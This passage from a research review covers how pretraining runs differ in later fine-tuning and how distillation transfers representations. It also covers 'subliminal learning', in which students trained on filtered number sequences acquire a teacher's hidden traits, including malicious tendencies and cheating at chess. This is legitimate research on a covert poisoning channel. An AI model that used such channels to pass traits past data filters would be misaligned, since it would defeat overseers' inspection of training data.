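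This much remaining variation is surprising, given Park's finding that training on several tasks makes representations more alike. But a CKA of 0.85 leaves room for differences, and CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. The small network described earlier, which output an easy and a hard property equally well, shows that something the output depends on can account for very little of the variance in activations. How two regional maps fit together could be such a detail.

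### No lucky starting weights

If good runs succeeded because of their initial weights, developers could save those weights and reuse them. Yang and Park tested whether the initial weights were responsible. They took ten seeds, paired the initial weights from each with the data order from every other, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full.

A seed's score did not transfer with either its initial weights or its data order. The initial weights of the best of the ten seeds averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial weights. Across the grid, a seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average for its initial weights and 0.02 with the average for its data order. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the seeds it came from (0.30 and 0.25).

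Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction, in which certain initial weights suit certain data orders. A simpler explanation is that each combination gives an independent random result, as a new seed would. Of the 90 combinations, 14 passed the threshold and two reached 0.30. With 90 entirely new seeds, about 20 would be expected to pass and about five to reach 0.30, a difference small enough to be chance. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting weights can alter a network's predictions as much as a new seed does. Each combination was pretrained only once, so the grid cannot distinguish the two explanations. Repeating a good combination with a tiny change to the initial weights would help distinguish them.

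### Supplying the true map

The evidence so far shows that something about the pretrained network matters, but not that it is the representation of the cities. Yang and Park therefore gave some models the cities' true coordinates directly. They used a learned linear function to turn each city's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. During both pretraining and fine-tuning, they added this vector to the activations at the last digit of the city's number, before every layer except the first.

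| Coordinates supplied | Accuracy within a region | Accuracy across regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled among the cities | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The gain came from the correct geometry, not from having a clear label for each city. Shuffled coordinates also give every city its own consistent vector, but they did not help at all across regions.

These are averages over six pretraining seeds with four fine-tuning seeds each. They come from a separate version of the experiment with eight pretraining tasks and other training settings, so the 0.90 can't be compared directly with the 0.50 of the best ordinary run. The models relied on the supplied coordinates instead of building their own map, and accuracy fell to chance or below when the coordinates were removed at test time. The experiment shows that a correct map is enough for fine-tuning to generalise when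 the network has had it since the start of pretraining, but not that ordinary runs fail because they lack one.

### Copying activations and copying outputs

A more direct test is to move a representation from a good run into a poor one. In *representation distillation*, the poor run becomes a student and the good run a teacher whose weights stay frozen. For an input x, the student's training adds the loss

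L_RD(θ) = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where θ stands for the student's weights and h₅ for the activations after the fifth of the six layers. The procedure has two stages. In the first, the student continues training on ordinary pretraining text, without any examples of the new task, while this loss draws its activations towards the teacher's. In the second, it learns the new task with the same loss still switched on at a weight of 2.

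*Behaviour distillation* uses the same text and number of steps but instead minimises the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Yang and Park tried both methods on two poor runs, along with several partial versions of the procedure.

| Procedure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Copy the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Keep layer 5 close to the student's own activations | 0.09 | 0.10 |
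| Copy layer 5, then fine-tune as usual | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy layer 5, then keep it close to its new state | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Copy layer 5, then let it change only slowly | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Copy layer 5, and continue copying during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Only the full procedure took both runs well past the threshold of 0.205. Copying the outputs reduced each run's KL divergence from the teacher, from 0.060 to 0.026 in run A and from 0.095 to 0.021 in run B, but it did not help with the new task. Increasing its weight fivefold raised the scores to only 0.11 and 0.10.

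The intermediate rows qualify the claim that pretraining decides the outcome. A student given the good representation and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way lost most of the benefit, or never showed any. Like the features in the linear example, the new map had to be preserved while the model learned the task. Holding it near its new state, or letting it change only slowly, was less effective than continuing to pull it towards the teacher. The teacher's activations on the fine-tuning text therefore provide more than a good starting point, even though that text never mixed the two regions.

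Identifiability theory helps explain why copying outputs can fail. Two models with identical output probabilities are guaranteed to have linearly related last layers only if there are more possible outputs than neurons in that layer. These models have a vocabulary of 73 tokens and 128 neurons per layer, so even a perfect copy of the teacher's outputs could leave part of the student's last layer undetermined. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Copying activations also gives the student 128 numbers to match at each position, instead of 73 probabilities.

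To test whether the choice of teacher mattered, Yang and Park used 274 of their runs, one at a time, as teachers for the same poor run, with a shorter procedure. Every teacher raised the student's score at least slightly, and the best raised it to 0.32. The student's score had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the teacher itself generalised when the teacher's representation was held steady during fine-tuning. They also used one good teacher for eight students. It raised seven of them from between 0.07 and 0.15 to between 0.27 and 0.35, and the eighth to 0.20.

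### Joining two maps

In all these runs, pretraining had at least provided the information needed to join the two regions. Yang and Park also trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models learned a good map of each region, but the data left the relative position of the two maps almost unconstrained. Sliding the whole map of the Americas east changes no distance, area or angle within the Americas. Rotating it contradicts only certain kinds of statement, such as those about Manhattan distance (distance measured along a grid).

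None of 30 fine-tuning runs from such models passed the threshold. The researchers then supplied the missing information late, by training the models on all seven original tasks with statements that did relate the two regions. This blurred the boundary between the maps but did not merge them, and none of 25 fine-tuning runs after this training passed the threshold. Given the sample sizes, the true success rates are probably below 10 percent without the late training and 11 percent with it.

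Representation distillation from a teacher trained on the regions together raised the score from 0.08 to 0.32. Training the student to match the same teacher's outputs left the score at 0.08, even though the student's KL divergence from the teacher fell from 0.275 to 0.020. The regions were still separate in the fine-tuning examples, so the student must have learned how they fit together from the teacher's activations.

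Adding data late failed to merge the maps, which suggests that more examples may not be enough to repair a representation. This agrees with Park's observation that maps settle early in training, which Yang and Park also saw in their own runs. However, the late training used one set of methods at one small scale, so a higher learning rate or much longer training might have merged the maps. Distillation shows that weights for a joined map exist and that gradient descent can reach them from the separated maps, but ordinary training lacked a loss that pointed in that direction.

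### Fine-tuning with the map held still

Nearly all the runs learned to answer questions within a region, including the ones with poor maps. Fine-tuning could alter the map, so a model could get the angles within each region right by moving cities around on it, with no pressure to preserve how the regions fit together. Consistent with this, runs that generalised better tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40), and the difference was in the layers up to the fifth, where the researchers read out the map.

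They therefore repeated the fine-tuning of all 278 runs with a penalty on changes to layer 5. The penalty is the same distillation loss, but its target is the model's own activations from a little earlier, refreshed at intervals, so the map can still change, but only slowly.

This separated runs that had looked alike after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy within a region now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with cross-region accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with good maps could still learn the task, while those with poor maps mostly could not even fit the kind of questions they had trained on. The new task doesn't require moving any city, so a model that can learn it only by moving cities probably had them in the wrong places or in a form that the later layers could not use.

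This is useful in practice because developers often lack examples of the unusual inputs on which a model might later fail. With the penalty in place, accuracy on ordinary test questions was enough to identify most of the runs that would generalise. A cutoff of 0.70 worked well, and ranking runs by this accuracy placed a generalising run above a non-generalising one about 95 percent of the time. However, developers have to fine-tune each candidate before they can measure its accuracy.

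In two good runs, a strong penalty tying the activations to their original pretrained state lowered the final score, whereas refreshing the penalty's target raised it to between 0.31 and 0.35, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for ordinary fine-tuning. A poor run scored between 0.06 and 0.09 in every condition. The penalty also reduced forgetting in some cases. In one of the best runs, it cut the error on the original distance task after fine-tuning from 435 to 183 map units, but three weaker runs forgot as much as they did without it.

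Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues assumed the features were good and asked how to avoid damaging them. In the experiments with the penalty, protecting features helped only when they were good to begin with. This fits the finding by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues that poorer features benefit from being changed.

### Two-step questions in Pythia

Maps of numbered cities are very different from ordinary language, so Yang and Park repeated the distillation in real language models. They used the Pythia pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues had released, ten with 160 million parameters and ten with 410 million.

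The new task concerned 400 invented people, 60 invented cities and 20 invented countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included the two-step question of which country the person lived in, along with the answer. The test used this question for the other 160 people, so a model had to combine two facts it had only seen separately. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05, and none of the models could answer any of the test questions before fine-tuning.

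With ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32 and the ten larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54. The researchers then had the weakest of the smaller models copy the activations of a stronger one (the teacher) at layer 10 of 12 during fine-tuning. This raised its score from 0.222 to 0.403. Holding layer 10 near the model's own original activations gave only 0.256, so most of the gain came from the teacher. All four fine-tuning runs with the teacher scored higher than all four without it.

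The experiments on the larger models used two teachers and two students. The table gives results for a distillation weight of 0.1, averaged over four fine-tuning seeds. "Own" means the target was the student's own original activations.

| Layer copied (of 24) | Student 1: teacher A, teacher B, own | Student 2: teacher A, teacher B, own |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.394, 0.388, 0.355 | 0.455, 0.445, 0.467 |
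| 20 | 0.467, 0.539, 0.381 | 0.523, 0.511, 0.358 |
| 22 | 0.494, 0.562, 0.417 | 0.542, 0.497, 0.361 |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.278 | 0.370 |

In 22 of 24 settings at layers 20 and 22, across three distillation weights, every run with a teacher beat every run without one. Part of this margin is due to a weak comparison, because holding a deep layer of the second student near its own activations did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The teachers still improved that student by 0.11 to 0.18 over ordinary fine-tuning.

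Copying a teacher's outputs did not work here either. After fine-tuning, student and teacher agreed on 92 to 96 percent of next tokens, but the student answered the two-step questions about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia's vocabulary has far more tokens than its layers have neurons, so the small vocabulary in the city experiments can't be the whole reason copying outputs failed there. However, agreement on the most likely token is a loose match, and models with nearly equal outputs can still have different representations.

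Copying a shallow layer achieved little. In the smaller model, copying layer 2 helped no more than holding the model's own activations steady, and in the larger one, the teachers made little difference at layer 16. Yang and Park do not establish why, but one likely reason is that a loss on the activations at layer 2 can change only the weights up to that layer, so the ten later layers can still process the copied activations as they did before. A loss at layer 10 can change the weights in every layer up to that one. The second step of the question may also depend on computation that happens only in later layers, after the model has worked out the person's city.

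However, the experiments don't fully separate the effect of layer depth from the effect of the weight. In the larger model, the researchers tried layers 8 and 12 only at weights of 0.5 and 2, much higher than the 0.05 to 0.2 they later used for the deep layers. At layer 12 with a weight of 2, the student with a teacher scored 0.28 and the one without scored 0.40. A lower weight at those layers might have done less harm.

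Another complication is that the better of the two teachers scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.48 when its representation was held steady, and the researchers chose it for that higher score. Students could therefore score higher than their teacher did with ordinary fine-tuning. In Pythia, as in the city world, a run can have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use.

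### Predicting a good run

Although moving a representation changes the outcome, nobody knows which property of a representation makes it good. Yang and Park found no correlation above 0.16 in absolute value between cross-region accuracy and any of several geometric summaries of the pretrained map, such as how many dimensions it occupied, how far apart the two regions lay, and how well a probe fitted to one region located cities in the other.

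A probe for the answer itself did better. The researchers showed each pretrained model questions from the new task, without any fine-tuning, and tried to read the correct angle from its activations at the equals sign. The 27 runs with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 best runs, while the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss included 2. Seven is much better than chance, but the other 20 runs the probe picked were not good, and the sample is too small to be sure that the probe identifies good runs better than the loss does. The probe also requires knowing the later task in advance.

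*Leveraging free energy in pretraining model selection for improved fine-tuning* (2024) proposes another candidate, which scores a pretrained model by the density of good solutions to later tasks among nearby weights. It reports that an estimate of this score, made without data from those tasks, correlates reliably with fine-tuning performance. Flatness, which Liu and colleagues favoured, is a related idea. Yang and Park did not include either measure in their comparison, so it is unknown whether either would identify the good runs among the 278.

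Their largest model had 410 million parameters. The evidence from larger models comes from experiments that changed the training method, not the seed. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. For a billion-parameter model trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size, the standard weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser to favour weights at which different sources of text, such as code and mathematics, produce similar gradients. At three billion parameters, this left the pretraining loss nearly the same as with the usual optimiser but improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of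 school mathematics problems, by 15 percent.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025), by contrast, compares many training setups and concludes that those with similar losses on the same pretraining data will have similar losses on many later tasks, even when their architectures differ greatly. These findings are easier to reconcile than they appear, because models with similar losses can differ considerably in accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, the loss on unfamiliar text fell by only 0.012. The cross-region failures in the city world would not have shown up in an average over mostly within-region questions.

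## Distillation experiments: traits passed on through outputs nobody trained

In Yang and Park's experiments, a student that copied the outputs of a teacher from a different pretraining run did not acquire the teacher's map. When student and teacher start from the same weights, copying outputs can pass on much more, including behaviour with no visible connection to those outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

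### Ghost outputs

The simplest case is a small teacher network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Ten of its outputs score the digits. It also has a few extra outputs, called ghost outputs in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), that are not included in its loss. All the outputs are computed from the same hidden layer, so training the teacher to recognise digits changes the ghost outputs, even though their own weights keep their random initial values.

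A student then learns to reproduce the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. Its training data contains no digits, labels or digit scores. Afterwards, the researchers test it on real digits, using the ten outputs that were left out of its training.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Teacher's initial weights, all trained | 75.2% |
| Teacher's initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
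| Teacher's initial weights, only the ghost weights trained | 8.4% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Guessing gives about 10 percent accuracy, so the student learned to classify digits only if it shared the teacher's starting weights and could change its hidden layer.

A network with one hidden neuron shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trained output by learning only its ghost output, which the teacher was never trained on. The hidden activation is h = wx, the trained output is h, and the ghost output is 2h. Training changes only w, which starts at 1 in both teacher and student. Training the teacher raises w to 1.5, so for the input x = 1 its trained output rises from 1 to 1.5 and its ghost output from 2 to 3. A student that learns to give a ghost output of 3 for the same input must also reach w = 1.5, so its trained output matches the teacher's. But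 if the student's ghost output is −2h, it reaches 3 only at w = −1.5, where the trained output is −1.5.

### The first step

The same argument works for a network of any size, as long as the teacher has moved only a little. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after training. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the copied outputs with respect to the weights. If d is small, the teacher's copied outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With half the squared difference as the loss, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

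Δθ = ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

dᵀΔθ = η·dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. In the one-neuron network, J = 2 and d = 0.5, so JᵀJd = 2 and dᵀJᵀJd = 1.

If the teacher took a single gradient step on its digit loss L, its parameter change is d = −ε∇L for small ε. The student's step then changes L by about −(η/ε)‖Jd‖², so to first order, copying the ghost outputs cannot raise the digit loss. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem.

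The formula also helps predict how much a student will learn. Before the student had trained, Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, averaged JᵀJd over the noise images and calculated the cosine between this first update and d. Across digit networks, the cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's later success.

The argument does not cover long training. A real teacher takes many steps, so d is neither small nor a gradient. In a real network, J also changes as soon as the student moves, so the student may not keep approaching the teacher as it would if the copied outputs depended linearly on the weights. The non-negative inner product can also be almost zero, and a student can move towards its teacher in weight space without getting better at the teacher's task.

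### Weak pushes over many steps

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured what happens after the first step. They trained students from 100 seeds to copy three ghost outputs and compared the gradients of the copying loss and the digit loss throughout training. The gradients pointed in partly the same direction on 78 percent of steps. Their average cosine was only 0.0075, which means they were nearly at right angles, but the students still reached an average accuracy of 55 percent, with individual runs between 26 and 76 percent.

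To test whether this slight agreement was the cause, they removed the part of each update that would have lowered the digit loss. Accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the students still matched the ghost outputs about as well as before. Students that can read digits and students that can't have nearly the same copying error, so the copying task leaves this ability unconstrained. Students gain it only through the path that training takes from the shared starting point.

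Li and colleagues follow the push from the ghost outputs to the digit scores. Let K(x, u) measure how far an update that changes the hidden features for a noise image u also changes them for a digit image x. This is the *kernel* of their account. Let W_z and W_h be the weights from the hidden layer to the digit outputs and the ghost outputs. If the teacher takes one step on x and the student one step on u, the student's digit scores for x change by about

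−ηη′·MMᵀ∇ℓ, where M = W_z K(x, u) W_hᵀ.

Here η and η′ are the student's and teacher's learning rates, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's digit loss with respect to its scores. MMᵀ has the same form as JᵀJ, so the change never points away from the direction that lowers the loss.

The formula suggests two limits on transfer. M has one column for each ghost output, so a few ghost outputs can pass on only a few directions at a time. Nothing transfers if K is zero, which means that noise and digits depend on the hidden layer in unrelated ways. In the experiments, accuracy rose sharply with the number of ghost outputs and levelled off between five and ten. Random noise worked better than real digit images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating more of the hidden layer.

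Over many steps, the formula gains other terms, which come from the teacher's other training images and from changes in the derivatives. Li and colleagues assume, without proving it, that these terms are noise that averages out. The weak but steady alignment measured in both projects is consistent with that assumption.

They also overstate the need for shared initialisation by calling it a strict prerequisite. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave students new random hidden layers but kept the teacher's initial output weights. The students still learned to classify digits if they had enough ghost outputs to copy, even when the student had an extra layer or was a convolutional network. But new random weights for the digit outputs kept accuracy at chance, and new ghost weights strongly suppressed the effect.

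The one-neuron network behaves the same way. A student that starts at w = −0.5 but has the teacher's ghost output, 2h, still ends at w = 1.5. The two networks have to share the arbitrary code that connects the hidden layer to the outputs.

### Number sequences from a biased teacher

In a language model, which has no separate ghost outputs, the next-token probabilities on one kind of text can serve the same purpose by passing on traits that affect behaviour on another kind. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

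Cloud and colleagues found that students acquired their teachers' preferences in experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B. Students also acquired malicious tendencies, and the effect also occurred with program code and written reasoning. In Li and colleagues' version with Qwen2.5-7B, the original model named the cat in 3.1 percent of answers. The figure was 91.1 percent for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, and 2.9 percent for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

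More complicated behaviour can also pass through unrelated text. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested several kinds on newer Qwen models.

| Behaviour | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network's outputs (R²) | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters in a list of words (accuracy) | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
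| Trying to cheat at chess (share of games) | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

The random network is the most informative case because its outputs follow an arbitrary rule that appears in no pretraining text. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule. The student was trained only on ordinary answers and lists of words, without any digits, yet it did better than the best linear formula, which has an R² of 0.27. The student learned the rule only when it copied the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position. Training on the words the teacher chose gave an R² of zero. Two other random networks gave weaker results.

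The chess students had trained only on numbers. Students of teachers without the cheating tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games. In another experiment, a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, so even an arbitrary condition can partly pass from teacher to student.

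In nearly all these experiments, the teacher and student share a base model. When Cloud and colleagues tried to pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, it did not transfer. "The same initialisation" here means the same pretrained network, including everything it learned from text, not just the same random weights at the start of pretraining.

### A direction that number data can carry

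Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a *steering vector*, a single direction that shifts behaviour when added to the activations. They compute a teacher vector, which is the average change in activations that the instruction to love cats produces as the model prepares to write numbers. They also compute a student vector, which is the average change that fine-tuning produces on the same prompts. During training, the student vector turns towards the teacher vector.

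Blank and colleagues used four interventions to test whether these vectors matter. First, they removed the teacher vector from an instructed teacher while it wrote its numbers, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Second, they added the vector to a model that had no instruction, and its numbers passed on the preference. Third, they added the student vector to the original model, which then favoured the animal without any training. Fourth, they reset the trained student's activations along that vector to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the new preference, so the vector causes much of the effect but not all of it.

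This suggests how training on numbers can pass on a liking for cats. The vector represents the trait, but it also happens to change the probabilities of numbers. A student with the same internal wiring can reduce its error on the numbers by learning the vector, and it then acquires the trait too. In a model with different wiring, fitting the same numbers leads to a different vector. Consistent with this, steering Qwen with its own vectors made it better at predicting its biased numbers, whereas steering OLMo with OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the traits that a vector could induce directly (rank correlation 0.75).

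In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give a different account of what the student learns. They compared teachers biased by an instruction with teachers biased by adding a vector to their activations. Students of the vector-biased teachers clearly reproduced the vector, at the same layer where it had been added to the teacher. Students of the instructed teachers acquired preferences that were at least as strong, but their activations hardly moved along the vector.

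This conflict comes partly from different definitions. Hadley and Gultepe derived their cat vector from prompts that asked the model to talk about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the instruction's effect while the model writes numbers. A student could follow the second direction without following the first. It is harder to reconcile Hadley and Gultepe's finding that, when they froze the model and trained only a vector at one layer, the vector reproduced the preference from the steered teachers' numbers but not from the instructed teachers' numbers. The two projects used mostly different models, and nobody has run both sets of tests on the same students.

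A single vector may be enough to pass on a liking for cats but not a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, the best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find matched their student on the random-network task for inputs within the training range, with an R² of 0.39. On inputs outside that range, the vector scored 0.11 and the student scored 0.29.

Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers carried the preference through learned associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened the transfer. The increase suggests that accidental connections carry the preference, though they tried only one version of this test.

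### How much depends on the training method

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that trait transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer either when they trained all the weights or when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent.

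Later results show that the training method affects how easily transfer happens, but that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, obtained transfer at all ranks and with all weights trained, after adjusting the learning rate for each case. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports transfer without an adaptive optimiser when the teacher is a steered model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent, and the preference still passed on.

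Nief and colleagues' other finding still holds. A Qwen student acquired a preference for wolves from training on numbers that followed an opening line introducing it as ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 98 percent of answers at the best rank when that line was present, but in 1 percent with Qwen's usual opening line, below the original model's 9 percent. Testing a student in only one context could easily miss a trait.

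### Neighbouring traits and pictures

The trait a student acquires is often broader than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the student's probabilities of 30 related answers. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". In 75 percent of 900 such comparisons, another trait gained more than the teacher's own, usually one from the same family of colours, animals or cities.

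The change can also affect how models represent and generate images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number sequences to train student models that process both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated photographs shifted towards the teacher's favourite thing. When a student supplied the text representations for an image generator, prompts such as "My favorite cute creature" produced the teacher's favourite animal more often, by 9 percentage points for cats. Favourite colours and art styles barely appeared.

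The teacher's topic passed to the student more reliably than its attitude toward that topic. Students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model.

### Teachers and students from different runs

Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether a common origin is necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models whose initial weights, data order or training texts differed in known ways. They retrained two of the Pythia models because the published versions, which were supposed to have different initial weights, turned out to have the same ones. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain among successful runs only.

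| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different texts | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
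| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer succeeded more often than chance in every row, so it does not require a common origin. But it was much weaker without one, although the largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order was 61 points. The strongest Pythia results came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing, so most of the benefit of using the same model came from sharing the finished network, as with the refusal patterns of models from the same pretraining run.

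Some of the transfer between different models probably depends on features that both learned from language, not on coincidences. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a list. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer within the same model, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A student can learn from such a simple signal without sharing the details of the teacher's computation.

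Traits can also pass through the output vocabulary. Madl removed a favoured name from the copying loss, yet the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average. Words with similar meanings have similar output weights, so raising the scores of words similar to the name raised its score too. This effect did not depend on the initial weights, because separately trained models learn similar relations between words. Making the name's output weights independent of those of similar words stopped the effect, while random changes of the same size did not. By contrast, a tendency to agree with users' false statements passed mainly through the hidden layers.

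The distinction matters most when students copy probabilities instead of sampled text. With that method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when teacher and student came from the same model. But the copied probabilities include those of animal names, which directly reveal the teacher's preference. When the researchers removed these names from a loss on the teacher's ten most likely tokens, a weaker effect remained between teachers and students from the same model, but almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

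Ghost outputs, which are never trained, provide the clearest evidence that coincidental structure can pass behaviour from one model to another, because their weights are random numbers with no relation to digits. Traits probably also pass through such coincidences between language models that share a pretrained network. Measured transfer between models with separate origins is usually small, and where researchers have identified how it happens, it depends largely on regularities that both models learned.

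## Features that later training reuses, hides or amplifies

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before using it, so that it can hold conversations, refuse harmful requests or reason step by step. Each of these stages starts from a network that already has many features. Yang and Park could repeat their pretraining hundreds of times to see how the starting features affected a later task. With widely used models, researchers usually have to compare a single model before and after a later stage to see what happened to its existing features.

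### Old directions with new effects

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out long chains of thought before they answer. They often backtrack, meaning they stop, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

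They had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. Then they ran the same texts through the original Llama, which had received no reasoning training, and recorded its activations at layer 10. They averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction that distinguishes the text shortly before a backtrack from other text.

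Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The direction worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the original Llama backtrack, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. Pretraining may well have rewarded the direction for helping to predict ordinary text, but it can't have rewarded it for causing backtracking, since the direction caused none in the original model.

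The direction hardly raises the score of the word "wait" when one applies the output weights to it directly, so it doesn't simply push the model towards that word. Directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra backtracking. Ward and colleagues don't know what the direction represents. It was active in many places where no backtrack followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so it is at most part of the mechanism. They studied only one reasoning model.

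Fine-tuning can also reuse a whole circuit. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one of the boxes contained. In the original Llama 7B, they found 72 attention heads that could do this task without the model's other heads. These heads work in four groups. The first collects information at the box's original mention, the next two pass on the position of that mention, and the last uses the position to look up the object.

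The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

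Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1 percent or less. After arithmetic training, the old circuit alone did better than the whole original model, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit. Fine-tuning had also added heads to it. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a chain of thought as a series of switches between a small number of internal states. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training changed the pattern of switches, which the paper describes as a global reorganisation. Although this sounds quite different from accounts in which training reuses existing features, both may be right, because a model can keep its old directions and circuits but use them in a different order.

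### Abilities behind a small change

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. Suppose a model has learned to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and developers fine-tune it to count b instead. If every string in the new data happens to have two more b's than a's, the model can keep its old counter and add 2. It would then answer 5 for any string with three a's, which is correct if the string has five b's but wrong if it has four.

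Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call the added step a *wrapper* in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). In this example, g adds 2. The team studied such cases in small transformers trained on artificial grammars and in transformers whose weights they had compiled from a written program, so that they knew exactly what the model could do before fine-tuning.

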